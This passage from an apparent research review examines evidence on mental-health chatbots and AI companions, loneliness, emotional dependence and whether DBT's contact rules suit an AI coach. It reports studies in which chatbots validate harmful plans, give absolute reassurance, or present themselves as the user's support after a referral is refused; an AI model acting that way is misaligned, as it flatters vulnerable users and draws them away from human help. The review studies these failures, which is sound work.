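Comparing a treatment with a waiting list tends to make the treatment look better, because people who get the app expect to improve and people on the list know they have received nothing. The comparison also can't show whether Therabot's training mattered, or whether six hours with any friendly chatbot would have helped as much.

Other trials suggest a smaller benefit. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, pooled 14 randomised trials with 6,314 participants. They found an average improvement of 0.30 standard deviations, but the plausible range began barely above zero. Studies without a comparison group are even harder to interpret. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 305 adults who used a chatbot designed for mental health, but nobody knows how they would have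 fared without it. Two of the four researchers worked for Slingshot AI, an AI company.

Staff in the Therabot trial also read every message in near real time, a safeguard that most chatbot users don't have. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Michael Heinz, who led the study, told Dartmouth that no generative AI was ready to work in mental health entirely on its own. The trial therefore tested a supervised chatbot, and the same software might have done worse without supervision.

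### Reports from people in crisis

Ordinary chatbots seem to help less when people are in a personal crisis. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* covers 812 patients at the German clinic, of whom 245 had used a chatbot for their mental health, most often ChatGPT. Of the 197 who answered a question about personal crises, 121 had used a chatbot during one, and 82 of those said it hadn't helped. Patients decided for themselves what counted as a crisis. The table shows their answers by how often they had recently used a chatbot for their mental health.

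| Recent use | Never used it in a crisis | Used it in a crisis, helpful | Used it in a crisis, not helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Once** | 40 | 7 | 17 |
| **Weekly** | 32 | 23 | 52 |
| **Daily** | 4 | 9 | 13 |

Nearly all the daily users had turned to a chatbot in a crisis, and they were somewhat more likely than one-time users to have found it helpful. Perhaps a good experience in a crisis led people to use the chatbot more, as reinforcement would predict. Or daily users may have had more crises, and so more chances to have a helpful chat. The clinic asked all the questions at the same time, so it couldn't tell whether the helpful chats came before the daily use.

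More surprisingly, 65 people used a chatbot at least weekly even though it hadn't helped them in a crisis. They may have found it useful for other things, since patients also asked chatbots to explain diagnoses or organise their day. Some may have had nobody else to ask. So a company can't assume that its chatbot helps people in a crisis just because they return every week.

A hundred patients also described their experiences in their own words, and 17 of them mentioned acute distress, suicidal thoughts or similar situations. One had turned to a chatbot for company while planning a suicide attempt. We can't know whether the chat held this person back, made no difference or delayed a call for help. Another patient described using a chatbot "really way too much" and seemed unable to stop once they had started.

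The survey would have missed anyone a chatbot had helped so much that they never sought therapy, and it couldn't include anyone who had died.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent their suicide. The users surveyed may have been unusually positive about Replika, since people who were disappointed with it were more likely to have stopped using it. The reports of prevented suicides are still a reason not to cut off access without knowing what would replace it.

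### Companions compared with word games and people

Chatting with an AI companion can make people less lonely for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) describes an experiment in which people who had just talked to a companion were 0.40 standard deviations less lonely than a control group. De Freitas adds that this benefit continued through a week of daily use but didn't build up across sessions. Needing to renew the relief could keep someone coming back, although an evening with a friend may work much the same way.

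In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants sent screenshots as proof and earned bonuses for taking part on at least five days a week. Among the 155 who finished, Replika made no detectable difference to loneliness, social health or relationships with other people.

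After one week and after two, the Replika group reported a stronger wish for company, support and someone to talk to, by about half a point on a five-point scale. By the end of the study, the difference had disappeared. Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a greater desire to connect with other people, which would be encouraging, but the questions didn't specify people, so some participants may have wanted to talk to Replika.

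Four weeks after the study ended, 65 people from each group replied to a follow-up. In the Replika group, only 14 had kept chatting after the study, and six were still doing so. In the word-game group, 40 had kept playing, and 26 still played. Constant access to a friendly chatbot is evidently not enough to form a habit in most people.

However, these participants hadn't gone looking for a companion. For security, the researchers had also asked them not to tell Replika anything sensitive. Many would therefore have missed the relief of confessing a fear, which might have been what brought Colin back. The study is better evidence about casual users than about people who use a chatbot to relieve distress.

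Guingrich and Graziano identified 31 people in the Replika group who might be at greater risk because they tended to be lonelier and more neurotic, and to have lower self-esteem and more mental health conditions. These people did not report larger effects on their social lives, good or bad, than the other 47. With so few people, though, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

How human Replika appeared to users seemed to matter more. People who attributed more feelings and consciousness to it reported larger effects on their relationships, mostly for the better. But they did no better or worse on a separate measure of social health, so they may have been describing how they felt about Replika more than any change in their lives.

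De Freitas describes a trial by Li, Folk and others in which daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a supportive chatbot. The human pairs had first met briefly in person, and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, so the comparison may not have been entirely fair. In an earlier experiment, an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger. The results may differ because people gain more from each other as they get to know one another, which a single conversation would be too short to show.

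Colin doesn't have a willing stranger to text at two in the morning, so the trial is more relevant to his daytime use. If he gets into the habit of telling the chatbot things he might have mentioned to a colleague at lunch, he could lose some of the benefit of even casual contact.

An AI can also make people feel closer to those around them. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which students with a wellness companion became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students without one. So the effect on human contact may depend on what the companion encourages people to do.

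### A month of conversations with ChatGPT

In the largest experiment on daily use, a 2025 collaboration with OpenAI, Cathy Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or any topics the person liked.

According to Guingrich and Graziano's summary, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but also spent slightly less time with other people. Everyone used ChatGPT, so there was no group without it to compare them with, and both changes might have happened anyway. For instance, a holiday or bad weather could affect how much people go out.

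People who talked to ChatGPT for longer were lonelier, socialised less and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use. These associations were small. The researchers had not assigned anyone to talk for longer than five minutes, so unhappy people may have chosen to talk for longer.

Conversation topics, by contrast, were assigned at random. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared participants' stated preferences before and after the 28 days for whom they would talk to about personal issues.

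| Assigned topic | Preference for a human | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Personal** | Down 10.3% | Up 11.6% |
| **Anything** | Down 5.4% | Up 9.5% |
| **Non-personal** | Little change | Little change |

The study has no group without AI, but the people who discussed non-personal topics can serve as a comparison. They used ChatGPT just as regularly, and their preferences barely changed. So the shift probably came from discussing personal topics, not just from using ChatGPT.

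This is the best experimental evidence that AI support can make people more inclined to turn to AI first, as Colin did on the second night. Shi and colleagues call the process path dependence, meaning that earlier choices make some later ones more likely. In their account, people find AI better at emotional support than they expected and revise their beliefs about whom to ask. Reinforcement would produce the same shift even if no one's beliefs changed. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, and both may be true.

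But participants who had spent a month discussing personal matters with ChatGPT at the researchers' request may have stated the preference that seemed to fit the study. Even a real change isn't necessarily harmful. Participants had preferred humans to AI at the start, and some may have learned that AI is good enough for a minor worry. The shift would matter more if Colin stopped ringing his friend, but the study didn't record whom people went to for support.

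Shi and colleagues also argue that people often receive emotional support from AI without seeking it. Someone asks for help with a tense email, mentions how angry they are with a colleague, and gets a sympathetic reply. Colin might have started the same way, by asking for help with a text to his sister. If so, surveys of people who deliberately seek support from AI would miss the beginning of the habit.

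### A year with Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI in the United States and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so at the end. Among the 331 who were still using them, the number who described the relationship as some form of companionship rose from 173 to 217. The other 108, a quarter of those who replied, had stopped. People who had mainly wanted companionship at the start were no more likely than others to keep using chatbots.

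At the follow-up, people who used chatbots more intensively had lower well-being and spent less time with others in person. Based on Zhang and colleagues' figures, less in-person contact seems to explain only a small part of the lower well-being, although they conclude that it is the main explanation.

The researchers estimated how much of the link between chatbot use and lower well-being was due to less contact with other people by multiplying two associations. People who used chatbots one standard deviation more intensively spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and each standard deviation of time with others was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations higher well-being. Multiplying these gives about 0.02 standard deviations. A further 0.06 was not explained by contact. This remainder wasn't statistically significant, but it is three times as large as the part that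 contact does explain. The total is 0.08 standard deviations, which is a small difference for most purposes.

The order of events is a bigger problem. The researchers asked about human contact only at the follow-up, when they also asked about current chatbot use and well-being. Suppose Colin moves to a new city halfway through the year. He sees fewer people, becomes unhappy and talks to a chatbot in the evenings. His answers would look like those of someone whose chatbot had drawn him away from his friends. This is reverse causation, in which the supposed effect is really the cause. The analysis adjusted for how happy people were at the start, which helps with those who were already unhappy, but not with those whose lives got worse during the year.

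People's initial chatbot use had no detectable direct link with their well-being a year later. It was associated with lower well-being only through continued use, and that indirect association was at most 0.03 standard deviations. If heavy use did lasting damage to most people, the link would probably be clearer.

Attrition, the loss of participants between surveys, could have distorted these results in either direction. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return, mostly because they were no longer active on the website where Zhang and colleagues had recruited them. Heavy users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. Suppose 100 heavy users were doing well after a year and 100 were doing badly. If 20 of the first group and 40 of the second replied, two-thirds of the heavy users in the follow-up would be doing badly, although the true share was half.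 If instead the unhappiest people didn't reply, the results would look too good.

Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for dropout. They used each person's answers in the first survey and the amount of work they had done on the recruitment site to estimate their chance of returning, then included that estimate in the analysis. This may help with differences that were already visible at the start, but it can't reveal what happened to someone who had a breakdown in the eighth month and never logged in again.

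Self-selection is a separate problem, because people choose whether to start using a companion and whether to keep using it. To join the study, participants had to have used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three of its characters. Half had used it for more than a year. These criteria excluded anyone who tried it for a fortnight after a break-up, felt better and left, as well as anyone who found it upsetting and deleted it after a week. The results therefore describe people who had already settled into using Character.AI, and provide little evidence of what happens to someone who has just downloaded it.

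### Early signs of problematic use

In a randomised experiment in 2024, 89 adults spent at least ten minutes a day for five weeks talking to a chatbot about personal struggles, stress and similar subjects. Another 60 used AI as usual. The first group grew more attached to AI, but neither group became measurably more dependent on it. A year later, *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) surveyed 114 of these people about AI use that was hard to control and interfered with the rest of their lives.

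People who reported stronger motives for using AI at the end of the experiment had more problematic use a year later, whether they wanted to escape their problems, have company, be entertained or get things done. This seemed to be mainly because they used AI to manage feelings and work through difficulties, and less because they used it often. Even people with practical motives tended to have more problems if they also used AI to cope in this way. Neither loneliness nor mental health at the start reliably predicted problematic use, though a study of 114 people could easily miss a modest link.

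If Suh and colleagues are right, a company that looks only at hours of use would worry about a programmer who uses a chatbot all day and may be fine, but would overlook Colin, who might be developing a problem with 20 minutes a night.

But part of the link may come from the questionnaire. On the scale that Suh and colleagues adapted, turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety is one sign of problematic use, so people who use AI to manage difficult feelings will tend to score higher even if they can stop whenever they like. Suh and colleagues also measured problematic use only at the end, so they can't show that it increased. Some people may already have had problems with their AI use before the experiment, and their motives may have been an early symptom rather than a cause.

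The scale also left out distress at being unable to use AI, because another part of the survey covered it. This distress and the loss of other ways of coping are the two signs of emotional dependence. The distress is easiest to see when a company changes its product. De Freitas reports that after Replika removed a feature for erotic role-play, users' Reddit posts showed more sadness and more signs of poor mental health than posts about OpenAI's move from GPT-4 to GPT-5. In a separate survey, Replika users expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet.

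People also grieve for friends without having been unhealthily dependent on them. Still, someone attached to an AI companion might be all right while it is available, and a survey taken then would miss the risk.

### Crises that the studies didn't count

None of these studies tested whether people have more crises because of how an AI responds to them. Fang and colleagues varied the topic and the voice, but not how ChatGPT responded to distress. In the study with word games, everyone in the chatbot group used the same app. The surveys covered how people felt and how they used AI, but not what the chatbot had said to them.

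The Therabot trial came closest to showing whether crisis messages became more frequent, because staff recorded how often they had to step in. But a total of 15 interventions doesn't show whether any one person sent more of these messages over time, and the waiting list can't serve as a comparison because people on it had no chatbot to message.

Jacobson told Hepburn that when Therabot detected a serious risk during the trial, a red button with emergency contacts began to flash and the app alerted the research team, who then got in touch with the participant. Therabot continued the conversation because Jacobson thought someone willing to talk to it might not accept any other help. This seems humane and sensible, but it means that staff contacted participants after a crisis message and not after a message about an ordinary bad day. If crisis messages had increased, it would have been hard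 to tell whether the chatbot or the staff had reinforced them.

A few of Therabot's users could also have become much worse, even though the group improved by an average of 3.5 points more than the waiting list. With only 106 people in the group, the trial was too small to show much about rare events such as suicide attempts.

People at high risk were mostly missing from the trial anyway. It excluded anyone in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis, according to its registry entry, Veeva's *Chatbot for Depression Anxiety and Eating Disorders*. This was a reasonable precaution with an untested chatbot, and some participants turned out to have suicidal thoughts. But the exclusion ruled out many of the people for whom Linehan developed DBT.

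These people might respond differently. In the green card trial, offering an on-call psychiatrist may have increased self-harm among people who had harmed themselves before, though the result could be due to chance. Chatbots could have a similar effect on such people even if they help adults with depression or anxiety. The German survey included patients who had been close to suicide, but each patient answered only once, so it can't show whether their crises became more or less frequent after they started talking to a chatbot.

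## Could an AI follow the contact rules of dialectical behaviour therapy?

DBT therapists have spent decades working out when to talk to suicidal people and when to hold back. A chatbot given the same rules would coach people before a crisis, keep chats short and pause after self-harm. It could easily do each of these things, but knowing when to do them would be hard, because that depends on what the person gets from sending a message.

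### What DBT psychologists hope for and fear

*Possible Role and Function of AI Conversational Agents in Dialectical Behavior Therapy*, published in September 2026, describes interviews with 17 Swedish DBT psychologists about what they expected from an AI that took part in treatment. The study did not test an AI, and the researchers chose not to show the psychologists a chatbot because it would soon have been out of date and might have steered their answers. The interviews, from the first half of 2025, are therefore evidence of what therapists expect, but provide little evidence of what AI does. The researcher who conducted most of them is a DBT therapist who is also building a chatbot of this kind.

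Many of the psychologists thought of phone coaching as a possible use for AI. Patients often need coaching at night, when therapists aren't available, and some never call because they don't want to be a burden. An AI would be available at night, and one psychologist pointed out that it also wouldn't tire of patients who "need to hear something very many times". The researchers call this imagined coach the "stoic helper" and note that it has qualities the psychologists found hard to sustain in their own work.

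The psychologists also worried that patients would rely on the AI instead of learning skills. One asked what would happen if a patient lost this "external auxiliary ego", a source of coping outside the person. Another feared that AI would be "too good at validating the invalid". In DBT, validation means telling people that their reaction makes sense given their history and situation, without endorsing anything harmful. A therapist might validate a patient's shame after an argument, but not the patient's conclusion that they can't cope.

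The researchers call an AI that gets this wrong the "well-intended accommodator". In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), several people who use chatbots for support similarly complained that theirs was a "yes-man", and one wished it "would fight with me a little bit more".

Some psychologists feared that a patient who chatted with an AI for hours a day would come to trust it more than the therapist. They suggested waiting until patient and therapist had built some trust before introducing an AI.

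The researchers' main idea is functional ambiguity, the difficulty of telling whether an AI's reply is helping someone change or hindering them. The same words may be coaching for one person and reassurance for another. Functional ambiguity differs from sycophancy because calling a reply sycophantic means judging it unhelpful, and in ambiguous cases nobody can reliably make that judgement yet. The researchers argue that an AI in this position won't stay neutral, because language models tend to agree with their users.

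### One message from three people

Suppose Ana, Tom and Colin are all in DBT, and each writes to an AI coach at eleven at night: "I can't cope, please talk to me." Ana hasn't tried a skill yet, Tom has tried two, and Colin is asking for the sixth time that night. The AI first has to find out whether any of them is in danger. If none is, DBT would favour a different reply for each.

| | A reply DBT might favour | What the AI must know |
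|---|---|---|
| **Ana, no skill yet** | "That sounds awful. Which skill could you try for the next ten minutes? Tell me how it goes." | What has happened, and which skills she has learned |
| **Tom, two skills tried** | "You've tried two things already, which is hard when you feel like this. What happened with each?" | Which skills he tried, for how long, and whether they helped at all |
| **Colin, sixth request** | "I can tell it's still bad. I won't guess at your sister's mood again, but let's go back to the plan we made at ten." | What he asked the other five times, what they planned, and whether he is getting worse |

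Ana's message may be a sign of progress. If she used to tell people only after hurting herself, a DBT therapist would want her to write beforehand, as she did here, and she should get a prompt, kind reply and then a skill to use. Swales and Heard, in a chapter on DBT phone coaching, write that the coach helps a client choose and practise skills for the most immediate problem, and doesn't offer psychotherapy or general support. An AI that spent 40 minutes exploring Ana's feelings might be good company, but it wouldn't be doing what Swales and Heard describe as coaching.

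Tom has already done what Ana still needs to do. If he got the same reply as Ana, his effort would go unrewarded, and he might repeat the exercise that had just failed. He may also be in more danger than Ana, since two of the things that were supposed to help him haven't worked.

Colin's case is the hardest. If he keeps asking whether he has ruined things with his sister, a sixth answer would probably act as reassurance, and an AI may well give it. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), a study of long mental health chats with language models, found that the models most often overstepped by giving absolute reassurance and promising zero risk. *Can I Trust My Body?* (2026), a first-person study of using ChatGPT during panic attacks, describes how an answer could reassure and still leave a wish to check again.

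But Colin might also be writing for the sixth time because the plan isn't working and he is becoming desperate. Sending him back to it could then be dangerous. The AI can't tell which is true from the number of messages, so it has to know what he wrote, including in any separate chat.

Chapman warns that human therapists, too, can reinforce a client's refusal to try skills by staying on the phone longer when the client refuses. A chatbot, which has no need to end the conversation as a therapist does, would make the same mistake if it answered each of Colin's refusals with a new list of suggestions.

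An AI can find out some of what it needs by asking questions such as "What have you tried so far?", which would distinguish Ana from Tom in one message. Other information, such as physiological data, helps less. *MEM-STRESS* (2026) tested two versions of a stress chatbot. Both had a list of 48 DBT skills, but only one had data from a wearable. That version favoured skills that work through the body, and mentioned problem solving in only 1.3% of sessions, compared with 11.7% for the other. What an AI knows about someone affects what it recommends, but a wearable wouldn't reveal that Tom had already tried to calm his body and failed.

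Even with good information, the function of a reply becomes clear only later. If Ana gets through more evenings alone over the next two months, the AI was probably coaching her, but if she writes more often and uses fewer skills, it probably wasn't. A therapist on the phone also has to guess, and learns more at the next session. It therefore seems fairer to ask that an AI guess about as well as a tired therapist, and that somebody check its guesses afterwards, than to demand that it never misjudge a message.

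### How DBT coaching tools have done so far

The idea of an automated DBT coach is older than generative AI. Nextgov's *Smart phone as patient tool* (2010) describes a phone app for people with borderline personality disorder, intended partly for the hours when they couldn't reach their therapist. In *The DBT Coach Mobile Application as an adjunct to treatment*, Rizvi, Hughes and Thomas gave such an app to 16 people with the disorder who had recently self-injured or attempted suicide and were starting six months of standard DBT.

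Their distress and urges to self-harm fell after they used the app. The median number of uses was only 11.5 over the whole treatment and a three-month follow-up. People who used it more had larger reductions in self-injury, but app use wasn't related to any other outcome. Most of these people didn't use the app constantly even though it was always available, but the app offered far less company than a modern chatbot.

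In *The DBT Coach App as an adjunct to a comprehensive DBT programme*, Ramzan, Camp and Tranah studied an unrelated app with the same name among 15 adolescents in a British DBT service. At the start, 11 thought they would be more likely to use the app than to call their therapist. That could spare therapists some calls at night. But Chapman values phone coaching partly because it lets clients practise asking another person for help, which many of his clients find difficult. An app can't offer much of that practice.

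Offering DBT skills without the rest of the therapy may not be safe, either. *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022) reports a trial with nearly 19,000 US outpatients who had frequent suicidal thoughts. The trial offered one group training in four DBT skills, mostly through online messages, in addition to usual care. Over 18 months, 206 of the 6,227 people in this group harmed themselves, in some cases fatally, compared with 162 of the 6,187 who had usual care alone. The offer raised the risk by 29%, with a plausible range from 2% to 64%.

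The trial didn't involve AI, and only 39% of those offered the training actively took part. *Feasibility, Acceptability, and Potential Efficacy of a Self-Guided Internet-Delivered Dialectical Behavior Therapy*, which tested a different online programme, mentions a suggestion that poor implementation was partly to blame. The result doesn't show that the skills themselves are harmful, but a company that copied one part of DBT into an app couldn't assume it would be harmless.

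Generative chatbots can fit a skill to someone's situation, which older apps did poorly. *GenAI-DBT* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 45 university students to a chatbot designed to teach DBT mindfulness skills, an ordinary chatbot or web pages, all with the same teaching materials. Over four weeks, students with the DBT chatbot met their weekly practice target 71% of the time, compared with 53% for the web pages and 42% for the ordinary chatbot. Their ability to manage their emotions improved no more than the other groups' did.

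One student complained that the DBT chatbot was "always pushing the steps forward" when a therapist might have paused. The Swedish psychologists feared the opposite, but an AI can also focus so much on skills that it fails to respond kindly.

In *Initial Risk Probing and Feasibility Testing of Glow*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for failures in Glow, a generative DBT coach for people at risk of HIV and substance use problems. One part leads the user through a chain analysis, a DBT exercise for tracing step by step what led to a harmful behaviour. Another then suggests skills that could have broken the chain.

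The testers were 28 people with relevant experience and six staff from a community health organisation in Los Angeles. Each chose a behaviour to work on, such as using drugs after a rejection. A separate AI then wrote risky things someone might say about that behaviour, and the testers included these in a conversation with Glow.

Glow's skills part responded appropriately to 19 of 21 of these challenges, but its chain analysis part did so for only 8 of 18. The reported overall success rate is 73%, or 27 of 37, although the two parts' challenges add up to 39. When one tester asked whether it was reasonable to keep drinking until they felt relaxed, the chain analysis part replied that the thought "makes sense when you're feeling anxious". This reply validated the plan to keep drinking as well as the understandable anxiety. Wang and colleagues call this an "empathy trap".

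The skills part handled a similar challenge better. A tester asked why they should stop doing something that took the edge off and hurt nobody. Glow used the finished chain analysis to remind the tester that they had earlier said the feelings came back stronger afterwards. Knowing more about the user seems to reduce functional ambiguity, although the two parts also had different jobs and faced different challenges.

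The researchers also found 27 mistakes in Glow's descriptions of DBT skills. Fourteen were about TIPP, a set of quick ways to calm the body. In one example, Glow left out muscle relaxation. That omission is unlikely to hurt anyone, but it might confuse someone who had learned the full version in a skills group.

Splitting the AI's work between two calls to a language model might help with the empathy trap. According to *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), a model told both to validate and to challenge tends to fall back on validation. The chatbot in that study therefore used one call to write the reply and another to judge the user's progress. In Colin's case, the second call could check whether he was asking the same question again, but it would still have to guess how another answer would affect him.

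Both of these tests of generative DBT coaches excluded the people for whom DBT's contact rules matter most. Wang and colleagues excluded anyone who was still self-harming or had attempted suicide in the past six months, and Ye and colleagues excluded anyone who reported suicidal thoughts. These precautions were sensible, but the tests therefore provide no evidence of how such a coach would respond after a user self-harms.

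### What a 24-hour rule for an AI would require

A DBT therapist who pauses contact for a day after self-harm relies on arrangements that most chatbots lack.

The therapist has to know that the self-harm happened. A chatbot usually has only what the user types. It could mistake a short story or a memory from ten years ago for something that happened tonight, and lock out someone who hadn't hurt themselves. An app inside a DBT programme has better information. The one Ramzan and colleagues studied included a diary card for recording self-harm, and therapists could read the entries.

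The client also has to agree to the rule in advance. *Orienting Clients to Telephone Coaching in Dialectical Behavior Therapy* lists the reasons for the rule among six topics to cover with new clients. Ticking a box in an app's terms of use is a poor substitute, because people need to understand while they are calm why their coach might stop responding when they are distressed.

A client who can't phone their therapist tonight may still see them tomorrow, but someone whose only support is a chatbot has no upcoming session.

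Finally, someone else has to cover emergencies. A client handout from a DBT clinic, Ebright Collaborative, lists crisis lines alongside its rule that coaching stops for 24 hours. It also warns clients that the clinic may contact other people if a client sends a message that raises a serious safety concern and then doesn't answer. A chatbot company may not know who the user is or whom to call.

Giving out a crisis number may not be enough. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested how 17 chatbots respond when someone with suicidal thoughts turns down a referral to human help. Chatbots that persisted less with referrals more often presented themselves as the user's support (correlation −0.74 for replies to the first refusal). A chatbot that did this and then went silent for a day would have encouraged someone to depend on it just before becoming unavailable.

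### Could the rule be safe without these arrangements?

The main argument for trying it anyway is that a chatbot can undo a therapist's rule. Suppose Ana hurts herself, and her therapist won't take calls until tomorrow. If she can talk to a comforting app for two hours instead, her self-harm may still bring her comfort. If the app also paused after self-harm, she would have a reason to write to it before she acts. Losing a chatbot for a day may also be easier than losing a therapist, at least for someone with other people to talk to.

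Some people do value a firm response. A participant in *A Qualitative Evaluation of Young People's, Parents' and Carers' Experiences* said that before DBT, a professional had treated their self-harm as "a little bit normal". The participant thought DBT's more serious response, including the chain analysis they had to do each time they self-harmed, had helped them stop. But DBT therapists usually exempt adolescents from the 24-hour rule, so a day without contact was probably not the reason they stopped. An AI could take self-harm just as seriously without withholding contact.

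The rule would also give people a reason to hide self-harm, and the more they valued the chatbot, the stronger that reason would be. If Ana says nothing, the AI can't ask whether an injury needs treatment or encourage her to tell someone. A therapist might notice at the next session that something is wrong, but an app with no therapist involved probably wouldn't. Ana could also open a different chatbot, and the rule would then only have moved her to one with less information about her.

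People could feel abandoned if an AI locked them out straight after they admitted to self-harm. In Ramzan and colleagues' study, the app sometimes logged a teenager out when they were already distressed, and they described this as "another trigger". That was a technical fault, and a deliberate lockout could be much worse. Sophie, the former client who felt rejected when she had to wait 24 hours, had a whole clinical team, yet she told Lawson and Farquharson that this withdrawal of support was potentially retraumatising.

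Many people who self-harm have had similar experiences elsewhere. *Experiences of accessing psychological therapies for self‐harm* describes services that refused to support people who were still harming themselves, or told them to manage their own safety first. One person said, "A lot of services won't touch you." For some people, a chatbot may be the only support left. A clinician in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Use in Routine Mental Health Practice Among Australian Clinicians* said ChatGPT is "kind of the last resort" for students who have no trusted adult.

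These dangers seem greater than the one the rule is meant to prevent. There is little evidence that comforting people like Ana after self-harm leads them to self-harm more, whereas being alone with an injury or a continuing urge is plainly dangerous. A general chatbot should therefore not stop responding after a user self-harms.

Inside a DBT programme, however, it would be reasonable for the AI to pause its coaching when the therapist does, if Ana has agreed to the rule, her therapist can see what happened and someone else covers emergencies. If the AI kept coaching, Ana would get contradictory messages from the programme. During the pause, the app should still be able to check whether she is safe and connect her to emergency help.

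### Staying available without extra warmth

A milder version of the rule would keep the AI available but have it offer no extra warmth or time in response to self-harm. Suppose Ana writes that she hurt herself an hour ago. The AI asks whether she needs medical help, whether she still has urges to hurt herself and whether anyone is with her. If she is in danger, it helps her reach emergency services or someone nearby. If she isn't, it talks to her as it would on any other bad evening. It might help her choose a skill for the rest of the night and suggest that they talk the next day about what led to the self-harm.

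This is close to Chapman's advice for therapists who have to talk to a client soon after self-harm, but he would also make the call shorter and less reassuring than usual. Equal treatment seems safer for an AI because it doesn't reward Ana for hurting herself or penalise her for admitting it, so she has less reason to hide it.

Equal treatment also relies less on the AI detecting self-harm correctly. A 24-hour pause fails whenever the AI misses an act of self-harm or wrongly infers one. Under equal treatment, if the AI misreads a short story as a confession, the user only has to answer a few unnecessary questions about safety before carrying on. If Ana doesn't mention her self-harm, the AI treats her mostly as it would have anyway, but she misses the safety check, which could matter a great deal.

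The AI couldn't follow the limit on time strictly. According to training material from Psychotherapy Academy, therapists sometimes need longer than usual to assess whether a client's life is in danger. An AI that stuck to its usual length might skip an important question. It should take as long as it needs for safety and ask the questions plainly. Self-harm would then still bring Ana some extra attention, but the attention would be practical and she may not find it very rewarding.

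The effect of equal treatment also depends on how the AI normally replies. If Ana usually gets two brisk sentences, she would get the same after she has hurt herself, and she might conclude that nobody cares. The company would have to make the ordinary replies kinder first.

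## Which product limits and features change the balance?

A company could make the AI's ordinary replies kinder, slow them down or limit how long Colin chats. It could also have the AI ask him to try a skill first, check in on him, gradually do less for him or put him in touch with someone he knows. Most of these changes would affect only one of the behaviours that AI support might strengthen, and some could make another worse.

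### Break reminders and time caps

A break reminder should shorten long chats, but state laws usually set the interval at three hours. That is too long to affect Colin, who might be forming a habit with 20 minutes a night. People in the Therabot trial averaged about 15 minutes on the days they used it. Even on Character.AI, where users average around two hours a day (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 243 (Padilla)*, 2025), a typical user wouldn't reach the first reminder. California's law also doesn't define how long a pause has to be to reset the clock (Gluck, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, 2026).

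Most of these reminders also tell users that the chatbot isn't human, which attached users may already know. In the Reddit posts that *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* analysed, knowing that a companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, grief or distress.

A reminder could still give people a place to stop, which is useful if the companion ends every reply with a question. It would probably help Colin more if it responded to what he was doing, such as asking for the third time whether his sister is still angry, or opening the app after midnight for the fifth night running. But it would need careful wording, because "You've asked this three times" could sound like the impatience he went to an app to avoid.

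A time cap goes further and ends the chat. This should limit reassurance seeking and leave room for other ways of coping, but the user can still open a different app. The closest evidence comes from helplines, where limits reduced the number or length of calls, but there was little sign that callers became less suicidal.

Any cap also has to allow for emergencies. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that a new California law, SB 1119, will impose time limits on minors' use of chatbots. Suppose Maya, a 15-year-old, uses an AI that is equally warm whether or not she is in crisis, and reaches her limit at nine in the evening. With an exception for crises, she has a 0.95 chance of a long, warm chat for the rest of the night if she is in crisis, and no chance otherwise. ΔP therefore rises from 0 before nine to 0.95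 afterwards. Without the exception, a suicidal teenager who has reached the limit gets no answer.

The best compromise is probably to keep a plain safety service open after Maya reaches the limit. It would ask whether she was in danger and help her reach a person. A crisis would still bring her some attention, but it wouldn't restart the conversation with the companion that the limit had ended.

### Slower comfort, or a skill first

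A short delay should weaken reassurance seeking and the habit of going to the AI first. In the earlier example, a wait of about nine minutes was enough to make Colin's breathing exercise the better choice, though not on his worst nights. The delay may work better if he agrees to it in advance, as clients do with their therapists.

Delays have the same problem with emergencies as caps. If messages about suicide are exempt, Colin gets a faster reply by sounding suicidal, and if they aren't, someone in danger has to wait. A company could avoid this by delaying only the answer to a repeated question. The AI would reply to Colin immediately, check that he was safe and offer to come back to the question about his sister in ten minutes. By then, he might not need to ask, or he might have spent the ten minutes rewording the question, and the delay would only have made the ritual longer.

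Prompting users to try a coping skill before offering comfort should strengthen coping, because the AI's company then reinforces the attempt. Students who used the DBT mindfulness chatbot practised more than those who used an ordinary chatbot, but their ability to manage their emotions didn't improve any more. This is modest evidence that prompts change what people do, but it doesn't yet show that prompts make them feel better.

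The prompt could backfire with someone like Tom, who has already tried two skills, or with anyone who hears it as a condition for being listened to. DBT coaches reduce this risk by acknowledging the distress first. Colin could also learn to say he had done his breathing exercise when he hadn't, since the AI can't check.

### Equal warmth, check-ins and fading

Responding as warmly to good news as to bad should reduce crisis messages, because a crisis no longer brings anything extra. The most direct evidence is the experiment in which two people became less aggressive once aggression made no difference to what they received. The disadvantage is that the AI becomes better company every evening, so people may turn to it more. That is probably worth accepting for someone who has repeatedly harmed themselves, but less clearly so for Colin, who isn't in danger and already goes to the AI too readily.

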